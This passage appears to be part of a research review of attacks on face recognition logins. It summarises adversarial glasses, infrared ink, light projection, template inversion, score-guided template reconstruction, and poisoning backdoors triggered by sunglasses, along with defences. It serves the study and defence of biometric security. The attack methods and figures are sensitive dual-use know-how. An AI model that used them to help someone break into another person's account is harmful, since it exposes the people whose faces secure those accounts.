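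The closed set of identities probably helped the wearers too. Such a network divides 100% of its probability among the people it can recognize, so the target can score high without a close match if everyone else matches even less. But the test was harder than a login in one respect. The networks could also recognize the wearers, so the glasses had to prevent the correct answer as well as produce a wrong one.

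### Glasses and ink for infrared cameras

Many face logins, including Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello, use near-infrared light, which is just outside the range people can see. The camera lights the face with its own lamp, so the picture depends much less on the lighting in the room. The picture also has one brightness value per pixel instead of three colours. Both differences give an attacker fewer ways to change the picture, and Cohen and Sharif tested whether they make such systems safer.

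They had to adapt the method to the new camera. Their printer could produce only the middle part of the infrared brightness range, from about 40 to 180 out of 255. To cope with movement, they maximised the average result over many random variations in pose, distance, position of the glasses and camera noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. Their objective also penalised any other person's similarity that came close to the target's. This left a wide margin, so the attack could still succeed after losing some similarity in printing.

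Three people wore the printed glasses in a dark room to test them against six recognition models. On average, 98.33% of dodging attempts and 77.77% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Impersonation again depended heavily on the pairing. All ten photographs succeeded in 12 of the 18 pairings, and none did in two. Against one model that had been trained on adversarial examples, an average of 36.66% of impersonation attempts succeeded. As in 2016, the systems picked the most similar person on file, so the tests don't show how often the wearers would have met a login threshold.

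Patterned glasses are easy to notice. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, replaced them with patches of ink that absorbs infrared light but is transparent to the eye. The ink can only darken an area, so they searched for the best shapes and positions rather than colours. The search used the model's scores and needed no gradient. In a 35-second video with the head turning up to 30 degrees, four models misidentified the wearer in 82.46% of frames on average, compared with 64.18% for the glasses designed by Cohen and Sharif.

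But ink in random places also worked in about 46% of frames, so part of the effect came from merely disturbing the picture. Careful placement did better than random ink only because Xie and colleagues had also modelled how skin reflects infrared light. Without that model, success fell to about 45%. These figures count any misidentification. For physical attempts to impersonate a chosen person, the researchers reported that the model gave the wearer's true identity a lower probability, which doesn't establish that it accepted the wearer as the target. In digital tests, impersonation succeeded in 51.77% of attempts.

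### Lasers, projectors and reflections

Unlike a printed pattern, light can be changed during the attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera, where it produced a bright spot surrounded by rings. The attacker can vary the strength of the laser but has little control over the shape of the pattern, which made impersonation difficult. Fifteen people each tried 190 laser strengths against each of five randomly chosen targets. The most vulnerable target was matched in 22 of 2,850 attempts, or 0.77%, and two of the five were never matched. The researchers explain that some faces are too far apart in template space for a small disturbance to bring them together.

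They solved this by simulating the attack beforehand and picking promising combinations of attacker, target and laser strength. As an example, they give a success rate of 80% within eight seconds. To run the simulation, the attacker must know the model, the faces on file and the camera. The attacker also has to recruit someone whose face is already close enough to the target's for the attack to work.

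Each of the fifteen people could pass as at least one person in a database of 1,000. It is hard to know how much the laser contributed, because at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, an ordinary stranger would match somebody in such a database about 63% of the time, assuming independent comparisons.

Projectors give an attacker much finer control over the pattern. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested this with a projector and an ordinary web camera. Skin doesn't reflect light the way a white screen does, so Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, calculated how projected light mixes with daylight and reflects from skin. They also trained a network to imitate the processing inside a camera. The pattern has to line up with the face too, so they varied its position and angle during the calculation.

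In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a portable projector on five real people and five dummy heads or masks. Nearly every attack succeeded against ArcFace, a widely used recognition model. Of the physical results, this is the most worrying for a login because the test used a similarity score and a threshold. But the threshold was 0.28, slightly below the 0.30 typical of recent models at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and each attack counted the best of three photographs. If a single photograph succeeded 80% of the time, the best of three would succeed about 99% of the time. The office lighting was also constant, and the researchers reported no liveness check.

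In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect a picture of the victim towards the camera, which recorded a blend of two faces without any pattern having to be calculated. With the false match rate (FMR) set at 1%, five recognition models matched the blend to the chosen victim in 0% to 7.26% of frames. The paper's highest figure, 32.75% for ArcFace, was measured at an FMR of 5%, and most of those matches were with a third person who appeared in neither picture.

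A low match rate per frame can still be useful to an attacker when the login system keeps filming. The model that reported a match with the victim in 7.26% of frames did so at least once in 27 of 100 videos.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also ran three liveness detectors, which passed between about 80% and 96% of the blended frames. However, the "attackers" were photographs on a laptop screen, and the same detectors passed 90% to 95% of those photographs without the reflection. Because the detectors already failed to reject most of the laptop images, the experiment doesn't show whether a reflection would fool a working detector. The researchers chose photographs to make the test easier to repeat, and they argue that live people would have given the same results.

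Leonenkova and colleagues came closest to testing a real installation, since they attacked a commercial face recognition camera whose internals they couldn't see. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths while it displayed a pattern computed on other models. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for older patterns on the same screen. It still detected the person correctly when the screen was plain or showed a random pattern, so the effect did not come just from covering the mouth. The researchers had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than in print, but the failure rate fell to 48% without the smoothness term. These attacks were all dodging, which at a login would only keep the volunteers out of their own accounts.

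### What still defeats these attacks

The most consistent obstacle is an unfavourable pairing of attacker and target. It made the laser attack fail against two of five targets, and some of the printed glasses did not work in any photograph. An attacker with many possible accomplices can partly avoid the problem, but one who has to use her own face against a particular account may have no workable attack.

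Strict thresholds also help, although few of these experiments tested them. In 2016 a threshold reduced the success rate to zero for two of six pairings, and the tests with the projector and the reflection used settings that a bank would probably consider loose. Limiting the number of attempts helps too. If each attempt has a 16% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 58% of the time, so unlimited retries remove much of the protection that a difficult pairing provides.

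Movement and changing light remain a problem for the attacker. *VIPA* (2026), a study of projector attacks on recognition of objects rather than faces, points out that earlier inconspicuous methods assumed a single fixed view. A different camera may also make infrared-ink patches fail, because Xie and colleagues designed theirs for light of one wavelength. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that physical attacks often need special fabrication, extra hardware or a new calculation for each person.

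Liveness detection may stop an attack that would fool the recognition model. Liu and colleagues report that earlier physical attacks often failed these checks, for example because a mask covered too much of the face. A depth camera makes flat pictures less useful, but it doesn't rule out attacks with light. Li et al. (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, fooled systems that use depth images and reported that their attack worked despite random head movements.

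Few experiments have yet tested complete products. The survey by Wang, Zhou and colleagues cites 26 papers with physical tests in a laboratory, where researchers photograph the attacker and pass the picture to a recognition model, and only four that tested complete systems such as phones. At a guarded door, the guard can check that nobody is wearing anything on their face, as Cohen and Sharif suggest. This would catch most accessories, including patterned glasses, but perhaps not transparent ink.

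## Can an attacker succeed without seeing inside the model?

The attacker needed a copy of a recognition model to make most of the patterns in the previous section, because she followed the model's gradient. A company that runs face recognition on its own servers can keep its model secret, which leaves her without that model's gradient. She can still prepare a picture on another model and hope that it also works on the secret one. She can also steal the user's template and turn it back into a face, or work out the template from the scores the system returns. All three methods have produced false matches in experiments, but they have very different requirements.

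| Route | What the attacker needs from the target | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing beforehand | A photograph of the user and at least one recognition model of her own |
| Template inversion | The user's stored template | A network that turns such templates back into faces |
| Score-guided attack | Scores for her pictures against the user's reference | For the attacks with the fewest queries, her own recognition model and a network that inverts its templates |

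### Transfer from a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a model the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. She computes an adversarial example on the surrogate, where she can see every gradient, and then submits the picture to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to rely on similar features. *DiffAttack* (2026) separates these transfer-based attacks from query-based ones, which use the target's scores.

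Attackers often use several surrogates at once. Let f₁ to fₘ be the surrogates and yⱼ the template that surrogate j computes from a photograph of the user. The attacker looks for a picture v′ that maximises the average score

(1/m) · (⟨f₁(v′), y₁⟩ + … + ⟨fₘ(v′), yₘ⟩).

A picture that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. When DiffAttack targeted MobileFace, for example, it used three other open models, FaceNet, IRSE50 and IR152, as surrogates.

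*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) tested its own attack on the same four models. The attack adjusts an image generator for each pair of attacker and target, and the generator mainly changes the parts of the face that matter most to recognition. On average, the models accepted 85.90% of the resulting pictures as the target, and the pictures still looked like ordinary photographs.

Commercial systems seem to be harder targets. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) adapted a recent transfer attack by Salar and colleagues and tried it on Amazon's face comparison service, Rekognition. The attack succeeded 29.86% of the time at the default threshold of 80 on Rekognition's 0-to-100 confidence scale, and 3.41% at 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The 85.90% came from a different attack on different faces, so the target alone does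 not explain the gap.

Transfer also depends on whose face it is. Kim's team ran a standard gradient attack for dodging on two collections of photographs. When the changes were large enough, the altered photographs in both collections fooled the model used to make them 99.8% of the time. A second model was also fooled by 87.6% of those from LFW, where more than 75% of the faces are white, but by 5.3% of those from FairFace, where more than 75% are not white. The researchers attribute this gap to the usual training collections, which also contain mostly white faces, so two models represent white faces in similar ways and other faces much less similarly.

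An attack may fail even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the recognition model, because other software crops and resizes the picture first. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) made and tested dodging attacks on the same model, ArcFace, and changed only the face detector. They used seven detectors and 3,000 photographs of 300 people. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22% when it was tested with a different detector from the one used to make it. Other mismatches hardly mattered, and some left the success rate at 98% or more. The method used to shrink the picture made little difference.

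An attacker can partly compensate for a mismatch by computing the pattern for several detectors at once, which improved transfer by up to 27% in Croft and colleagues' tests. A mismatch would probably hurt impersonation at least as much as dodging, since impersonation requires a template close to one particular person's, while dodging only requires one far from the attacker's own.

### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

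A leaked database of templates can reveal people's faces, even though each template is only a list of 512 numbers, because a network can learn to turn templates back into photographs. The attacker runs many photographs of other people through the recognition model to get pairs of photographs and templates. She then trains a second network, called an inverse model, to produce the photograph from the template. She therefore needs a way to compute templates with the same recognition model, as well as the stolen template.

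*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) tested such rebuilt faces in two ways. The first test compared the rebuilt face with the photograph the template came from, as when an attacker returns to the login that leaked the template and the reference hasn't changed. The second compared it with another photograph of the same person, as when the victim has enrolled somewhere else with a different picture.

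In their 2026 paper, *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim and colleagues list a success rate of 95.20% for the 2017 attack at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and up to 98% for later ones. (This Kim and the first author of the 2025 paper are different people, but both teams work at Hanyang University in Seoul and have two members in common.)

*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) found that a face rebuilt from a leaked template can also get into a recognition system other than the one that leaked it. If a company replaces its model after a breach, the stolen templates become useless for direct comparison, but pictures an attacker has made from them may still work. The same paper found that more accurate recognition models were more vulnerable to reconstruction. This is plausible because a template that captures a person's identity more precisely gives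 the inverse model more information.

The attacker's main obstacle is getting the template. Paik and Hwang consider having it a strong assumption, since that takes a hack or a data breach, and the template must also be unprotected.

### Letting the score guide the search

An attacker who doesn't have the template can learn about it from similarity scores. The simplest method is to submit a picture, then make small changes and keep those that raise the score. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) described itself as the first work to recover recognisable faces from these scores alone, without knowing the templates or the model's design.

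Such searches take far too many attempts for a login. Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that the 2021 attack used 50,000 queries per face and a later one used 4,000. When they limited older methods to 100 queries, the success rate was only about 1% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

These methods use the score mostly to find out which changes help. But each score is also a measurement of the hidden template, and a few dozen can reveal a lot about it.

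### A hundred equations about one template

Let y be the user's template, which the attacker can't see, and let xᵢ be the template of the i-th picture she submits. The system compares the two, so its score is

sᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ₁y₁ + xᵢ₂y₂ + … + xᵢₙyₙ.

She knows sᵢ because the system returned it. She doesn't know exactly what template the target computed for her picture, but she can get an approximation from a surrogate model. That leaves the components of y as the only unknowns, and each score gives her one approximate linear equation about them. With the templates of all her pictures as the rows of a matrix A, and the scores in a list s, the equations become

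Ay ≈ s.

If she had 512 exact and independent equations, she could solve for all 512 components of y. With only 100, infinitely many vectors fit. Least squares finds the vectors that fit the scores best, and the attacker takes the shortest of them as her estimate ŷ. The formula is especially simple if the templates of her pictures have length one and are at right angles to each other:

ŷ = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

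Right angles also keep errors in individual scores from growing when she combines them. She then scales ŷ to length one and gives it to the surrogate's inverse model, which turns it into a face.

An invented example with three components shows how an attacker can succeed with an incomplete estimate of the template. Suppose the hidden template is y = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and the threshold is 0.7. The attacker submits two pictures with templates (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the system returns scores of 0.6 and 0.48. Her estimate is (0.6, 0.48, 0), or about (0.78, 0.62, 0) after scaling. Its score against y is about 0.77, so the system accepts it even though she has learned nothing about the third component.

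### How many directions are enough?

In 2025, Kim and colleagues worked out how close such an estimate gets on average. Suppose the attacker learns the part of y that lies in k directions at right angles to each other, out of d in total. The cosine between y and her scaled estimate equals the length of that part. Since y has length one, the squares of its d components add up to 1. If y is equally likely to point anywhere, no component is special, so each square averages 1/d. The k squares she knows therefore add up to k/d on average:

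E[cos²] = k/d.

For k = 128 and d = 512, this is 0.25, so the typical similarity is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A login set for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 accepts everything within about 68 degrees, so a quarter of the directions is enough. Individual cases rarely differ much from the average in a space with so many dimensions.

By the same formula, an attacker needs about dt² directions to reach a threshold t. For t = 0.37, typical of an FMR of 1 in 10,000, that is about 70 queries. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2026 that their test models need thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 for an FMR of one in a million, and at 0.52 the attacker would need about 138 queries. A stricter threshold therefore requires more queries, but not many more. An attacker can also succeed with fewer queries than the formula gives, because the templates of real faces cluster in some directions and she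 can choose her pictures accordingly.

### Three sources of error

*Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, published in 2024, already used this geometry in an attack with 100 queries. The attack worked at moderate thresholds but almost never at strict ones. Kim and colleagues traced the failure to three errors. First, the surrogate arranges faces somewhat differently from the target, so the equations are slightly wrong. Second, a hundred directions don't cover the whole template. Third, the inverse model produces a face whose template isn't exactly the one the attacker asked for.

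To see how much each error mattered, they removed the errors one at a time and measured how similar the result was to the real template.

| What the attacker has | Remaining errors | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Only a surrogate | All three | 0.33 |
| The target model itself | Too few directions, imperfect reconstruction | 0.46 |
| The target model and a perfect inverse | Too few directions | 0.53 |
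| The same, with the 100 best directions | Too few directions, but as little loss as possible | 0.64 |

In the first case, about 0.2% of the attempts passed the threshold for an FMR of one in a million, and in the last case more than 97% did.

The team then reduced all three errors without more queries against the victim. To correct the mismatch between models, they had the target service compare their own hundred pictures with one another, which showed how the service's arrangement of the pictures differed from the surrogate's. They chose the hundred directions with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They also built a more precise inverse model.

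When the team repeated the earlier attack on LFW, it succeeded 0.33% of the time against Amazon Rekognition at threshold 99. Better query directions alone raised this to 46.68%, while correcting for mismatch alone raised it to only 2.83%. Using both raised it to 56.10%, and adding the new inverse model raised it to 92.80%. The largest single improvement came from the better query directions, which required no knowledge of Amazon's model.

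### Results at strict thresholds

The attack achieved its 92.80% success rate with 100 scores per victim. The attacker also needs 4,950 comparisons among her own pictures, but she makes those only once, and none involves a victim. On two other collections of faces, the attack succeeded 95.24% and 96.87% of the time at the same threshold. At Amazon's default threshold of 80, it succeeded at least 99.87% of the time on all three collections.

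Kim and colleagues also attacked three open models at an estimated FMR of one in a million. Success on LFW ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. The attack succeeded more often on two of the three than on the surrogate, where the same method reached 76.83%. Those two models' templates lie closer to the hundred chosen directions, which apparently outweighed the attacker's lack of knowledge of the models.

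The estimated thresholds are unreliable, but they probably make the attack look weaker than it is. For each estimate, the team compared single photographs of 4,096 people, which gives about 8.4 million pairs. At an FMR of 1 in a million, only about eight of those pairs determine the threshold, although the team averaged over 1,000 such draws. For the model that resisted best, the threshold rose gradually to 0.30 as the FMR fell to 1 in 100,000, and then jumped to 0.52. A few photographs of one person filed under two names could cause a jump like that.

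At a threshold of 0.52, the model also rejected 68% of genuine pairs in a collection with large age differences, a rate too high for nearly all real login systems. At 0.30, the attack succeeded against it 99.63% of the time.

The researchers did not break into a working login. They sent image files straight to Amazon's interface, so the pictures never passed through a camera or a liveness check. They also saw a score for every picture, and nothing stopped them after a few failures. The rebuilt faces were only 128 by 128 pixels and hardly resembled the victims, so a guard who looked at one would probably notice the difference. With a different inverse model that produces sharper pictures, the success rate at threshold 99 fell to 53.92%. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine their method with existing ways of presenting a fake face to a camera, but they didn't test this.

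### Starting from a photograph of the target

The 2025 attack assumes the attacker already has a picture of the target, so she doesn't need scores from the login. She can buy access to the comparison service the login uses and submit the target's picture to it along with her own hundred faces.

This attack aims to make a face that the software takes for the target but that people see as somebody else, which holding up a photograph of the target would not achieve. The formula E[cos²] = k/d holds for any k directions, as long as the target's template has no special relation to them, so the attacker can take all of them from photographs of men, for example. The point closest to a woman's template within those directions may be close enough for a match, yet the image the inverse model produces from it still tends to look like a man.

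Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the service reported a match and the face had the intended sex. With the scores and their more successful inverse model, 86% to 94% of attempts against Rekognition succeeded at the default threshold. Without the scores, the same method relied on transfer and succeeded 24% to 48% of the time on LFW and almost never on FairFace. At threshold 99, the version with scores succeeded only 4.51% to 13.70% of the time on these collections, but 41% of the time in one test on celebrity portraits.

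The researchers also tested the faces on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They made profile pictures from their own selfies, changing features such as apparent sex, and opened accounts with them. Each app compared the profile picture with a live capture of the researcher and awarded a verification badge, though the attack worked only partially on Tinder.

A liveness check doesn't help here, because the person in front of the camera is live and the manipulated face is the one on file. The paper gives no success rate for these trials, so they show that the attack can work on a deployed service but not how often.

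### Hiding the score

The obvious defense is to return only "accept" or "reject". This removes the equations the 2026 attack depends on, and Kim and colleagues call it a straightforward solution. But someone inside the company, such as a developer who works on the login, may still see the raw scores. The 2025 paper also argues that European law may require companies to show confidence scores as part of a right to explanation. This objection seems weak for a login, because a company could explain its decision without giving a precise number to everyone who tries to log in.

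Hiding the score at the login also doesn't stop an attacker from buying scores elsewhere. The 2025 attack never needed the login's scores, and Paik and Hwang built their master faces with scores they bought. They put the score for each pair of their own pictures into a table S. If the templates of those pictures are the columns of a matrix A, then S = AᵀA. Standard linear algebra can split S into LᵀL, where L equals A except for an unknown rotation.

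The rotation doesn't matter, because it leaves all angles between templates unchanged. The attacker therefore gets an accurate map of where faces cluster for at most $100 in fees, but it doesn't show where an unknown user is.

An attacker can learn about a model even from yes-or-no answers. In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) attacked a small face-recognition login system with fewer than 130 queries. Their attacker had an account and submitted more and more distorted pictures of herself until the system rejected them. She trained a substitute model on the answers and used software that explains a model's decisions to find which parts of the picture mattered. Then she changed those parts and tried to log in with other people's user names.

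Depending on the recognition model, up to 93% of attackers got into some account. However, the system had only 50 users and assigned every face to one of them, so a false match was much easier than at a login that requires a minimum match score.

Companies can also make the scores less precise instead of hiding them. Rounding didn't stop the trial-and-error search in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020). The 2025 paper suggests adding random noise, which makes the system somewhat less accurate. If the noise is different each time, an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. Halving the noise takes four times as many queries, so adding noise mainly helps a system that already limits attempts.

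### Looking for suspicious queries

An attacker who searches by trial and error submits a series of pictures, each a slight variation on an earlier one. A provider can look for such series and refuse to answer. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that detect attacks this way.

Their own attack avoids the pattern. It fixes all hundred pictures in advance, so none depends on an earlier answer and the attacker can send them in any order. The pictures are also as different from one another as photographs of unrelated people, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would find nothing.

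A simpler rule would work better at a login, since a hundred different faces submitted for one user would be suspicious, and most logins would stop accepting attempts long before that. A provider could check whether the same hundred pictures are submitted for several users, but the attacker could prepare a new set. On a purchased service, a customer who compares many different faces may look like any other customer.

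### Models with a different template space

The third defense changes the model so that the attacker's equations no longer fit. In the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues trained a prototype that places photographs of the same person closer together than usual and spreads information more evenly over the template. This let them set the threshold at 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary models in their tests. On LFW, their attack produced a match in 2.5% to 15.5% of attempts against the prototype, down from 97% to 100% against two ordinary models.

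The stronger 2026 attack did even worse against a model trained by this method, succeeding 0.13% of the time at an FMR of one in a million. A milder change, which only spreads the templates of different people more evenly, reduced success to 41.33%, compared with about 85% and 89% against two ordinary models of the same design.

However, the attacker in the test with 0.13% success still used an ordinary surrogate. An attacker who knew the training method could train a surrogate the same way, which might restore much of the match between the two models. Kim and colleagues leave the effect of different surrogates to future work. Until somebody tests this, the 0.13% figure is better evidence that having an unusual model helps than that the defence will last.

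The 2025 team also tested four models trained on adversarial examples, and their score-guided attack never succeeded against them. But at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, these models recognised only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs, so they would lock out about half their users or more. A fifth model had a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a picture and recognised 84% of genuine pairs. The attack succeeded against it 76% to 91% of the time, because it generates a completely new face, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

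## Can the attacker corrupt the model or the enrolled face instead?

Almost all the attacks described so far begin with a model that works as its developers intended and a reference made from the right face. An attacker with access to the training photographs, the enrolment process or the stored template can corrupt the system before trying to log in. The attacker may then need only an ordinary pair of sunglasses to log in, or nothing unusual at all.

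### How a pair of sunglasses becomes a key

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which developers would notice in testing. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for inputs the attacker has chosen. The most useful result for an intruder is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the output the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears in the picture.

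Suppose an attacker adds photographs of many different people to the training data, all wearing the same purple sunglasses and all labelled "Alice". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and because the sunglasses are the only thing these people have in common, the model learns to treat them as a sign of Alice. Hardly any other training photographs contain the sunglasses, so this doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary pictures. But when a stranger puts them on, the model identifies the stranger as Alice.

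A trigger can be an ordinary object from a shop, and it can work for anyone who knows what it is, whereas the printed spectacle frames of 2016 needed a pattern calculated for each wearer.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested how few poisoned pictures an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Their attacker did not know the model or the other training data and could only add a few pictures, as a dishonest employee on the labelling team might. The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

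In the simplest version, the key was a single photograph. The team added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data, labelled as a person they had chosen, and in ten repetitions the model always identified the photograph as that person. Using glasses as the key took more poisoned pictures, because the glasses had to work on any face. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and it never worked with the wrong glasses. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

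The 57 poisoned pictures were about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they all carried the same name. An average person had about 470 pictures, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures under that name.

Real glasses were less reliable. Five people posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses while a camera photographed them from five angles. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures, two of the five passed as the target in every photograph. The other three still failed in some photographs, even with 200 poisoned pictures. The reading glasses worked less well than the sunglasses.

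### Backdoors in models that compute templates

The 2017 models chose among people they had been trained to recognise, so they could be trained to identify anyone in sunglasses as Alice. The model in a modern login usually hasn't processed any photos of Alice before she enrols. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for a fixed list of people performed poorly when the system compared templates. They made backdoors work with a new loss function (the formula that training minimises), but an attacker would need to control the training process to use it.

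Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) showed in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* that poisoned training photographs alone can make a model give similar templates to all faces with the trigger. To log in this way, attackers need an enrolled reference close to those templates, so an insider enrols while wearing the trigger. Other people who wear it can then log in as the insider.

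As an invented example, let the insider's template be (0, 1, 0) and the intruder's (1, 0, 0), which gives a score of 0. Suppose the trigger adds (0, 0, 2) to any template before the system scales it to length one. The templates become (0, 1, 2)/√5 and (1, 0, 2)/√5, and their score rises to 0.8. Without the trigger, the insider still scores 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 against the reference enrolled with it. That is above a typical threshold of 0.37, so the insider can keep using the door normally.

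With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, this attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on all five network designs that Le Roux and colleagues tested. They then poisoned fewer pictures for one of the designs. At least 99.5% of pairs still matched with one poisoned picture in 2,000, but at most 4.2% did with one in 10,000. The model trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so most batches at the lower rate contained no poisoned picture, and the researchers suspect that the trigger's effect faded between the batches that did.

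Another version of the attack needs no insider. It trains the model to match the trigger with many normally enrolled users, but in tests it never succeeded more than 15.2% of the time.

### Does a backdoor survive the rest of the login?

A trigger also has to get past the face detector and the liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete pipelines from two detectors, two liveness checks and five recognition models, and poisoned one component at a time. They multiplied the success rates at the three stages to get an overall survival rate. The table gives examples from one pipeline, with triggers added to the images digitally.

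| Poisoned component | Trigger | Detected as a face | Passed as live | Matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Recognition model | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Face detector | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

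The last row is the most surprising, because the recognition model in that test was clean. The poisoned detector reported the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step produced a distorted face. The recognition model was probably never trained on such faces, and it gave similar templates to distorted faces of different people.

These rates are hard to apply to a real login. For the same pipeline, the paper reports that the clean liveness check rejected 96% of live faces without a trigger. Three of the four rows depend on this check, which was useless for honest users if the 96% figure isn't a misprint.

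The physical test is more informative. The team used a beige sticky note as the trigger and, over two days, photographed ten people holding it. About 70% of attempts got through the whole pipeline when both photographs came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days. The lower figure is more relevant because people usually enrol long before an intruder would try to log in.

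An attacker can also poison the liveness check to let fake faces through. Tested separately, the poisoned checks passed at least 99.9% of fakes that carried the trigger. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) hides features of a fake face in photographs of live faces without visible changes, so a person inspecting the training photographs would probably miss them.

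### Keeping poison out of the training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues doubt that attackers could poison a commercial system's training data, because attackers often don't know which system they face. This is a good objection about outsiders, but it doesn't cover a dishonest employee or a supplier. Many companies buy photographs or use models that someone else trained.

The basic defence is data provenance, which means recording where every picture and model came from and who has changed it. Obvious statistical checks are a poor substitute. When Chen, Liu and colleagues discarded the 5% of training pictures that differed most from the average, they removed none of the poisoned ones.

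Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and limiting the number of pictures per person. Their attack put all the poisoned pictures under one name, so poisoning one picture in 2,000 would mean 500 pictures of a single "person" in a dataset of a million. They also noticed that models learn a trigger faster than real faces. When they removed the ten people whose pictures the model learned fastest, the backdoor disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

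A company that buys a finished model can do neither, so it has to trust its supplier or look for triggers at login. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes a way to detect and neutralise triggers in incoming pictures, but notes that natural-looking ones, such as make-up, hats and glasses, are especially hard to detect.

### One reference for several people

An insider can also attack a model whose training was not corrupted. In a method from Chen, Shen and colleagues, the insider enrols while wearing a mask with a specially calculated pattern, and accomplices match the enrolled reference by wearing the same pattern. Le Roux's group tested this in the pipeline from the table above and found a survival rate of 23.6%, similar to that of a small backdoor patch.

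With a suitable reference, the accomplices don't have to wear anything. Several people can share one reference if their templates all fall inside the cone around it. A natural target is the average of their templates, scaled to length one. If n templates are at right angles to one another, each has a similarity of 1/√n to that average, which is 0.71 for two people, 0.5 for four and 0.38 for seven. In theory, seven unrelated people could therefore share one reference at a threshold of 0.37, but the insider has to produce that template with their own face and whatever they can wear.

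In *UniID* (2024), Wu, Cheng and colleagues did this with a printed patch. They used gradients, much as for the adversarial patterns described earlier, to calculate a pattern that would move the insider's template towards the average of the accomplices' templates. The insider wore the patch only at enrolment, and afterwards everyone in the group could log in with a bare face.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded on average in 99.1% of cases with one accomplice, 87.1% with two, 69.4% with three and 11.3% with ten. An attack counted as successful only if every accomplice matched. The averages cover six recognition models and two collections of photographs.

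The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of accomplices. In a preliminary test with accomplices picked at random, only 22.2% of pairs and 3.3% of groups of three succeeded. The researchers then chose people whose templates were close to the insider's and to one another's. Some of them might have matched the insider without any patch, because four of the six models had a loose threshold of 0.24. Even at a stricter threshold with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, an insider would match about six people in LFW by chance.

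Wu and colleagues also attacked the commercial recognition software Face++ and ArcSoft with patches they had calculated on 11 other models. They used the manufacturers' recommended thresholds.

| Software | Patch | One accomplice | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Digital | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| ArcSoft | Digital | 86% | 27% | 12% |
| Face++ | Printed | 87% | 41% | 2% or less |
| ArcSoft | Printed | 86% | 47% | 2% or less |

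The printed patches are the better evidence. With only 20 volunteers, the researchers had far fewer look-alikes to choose from. The results held up across three brands of camera but depended on the light. The success rate was above 80% at ordinary indoor brightness and fell to nearly 10% in the brightest setting.

The most direct defence is to have somebody watch the enrolment and check that nothing is stuck to the person's face. This seems uncommon. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people, and about 85% had enrolled in a face recognition system without supervision. Some had uploaded a photograph.

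Software was less effective than the supervisor. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time with one accomplice when existing methods for detecting adversarial patches were used. Comparing the new reference with an older photograph of the insider might not help either, since the patch lowered the insider's own score by only about 0.1 in the paper's example. A much higher threshold would stop more accomplices, but the strictest settings in the study locked out nearly 40% of legitimate users.

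### Two people on one passport

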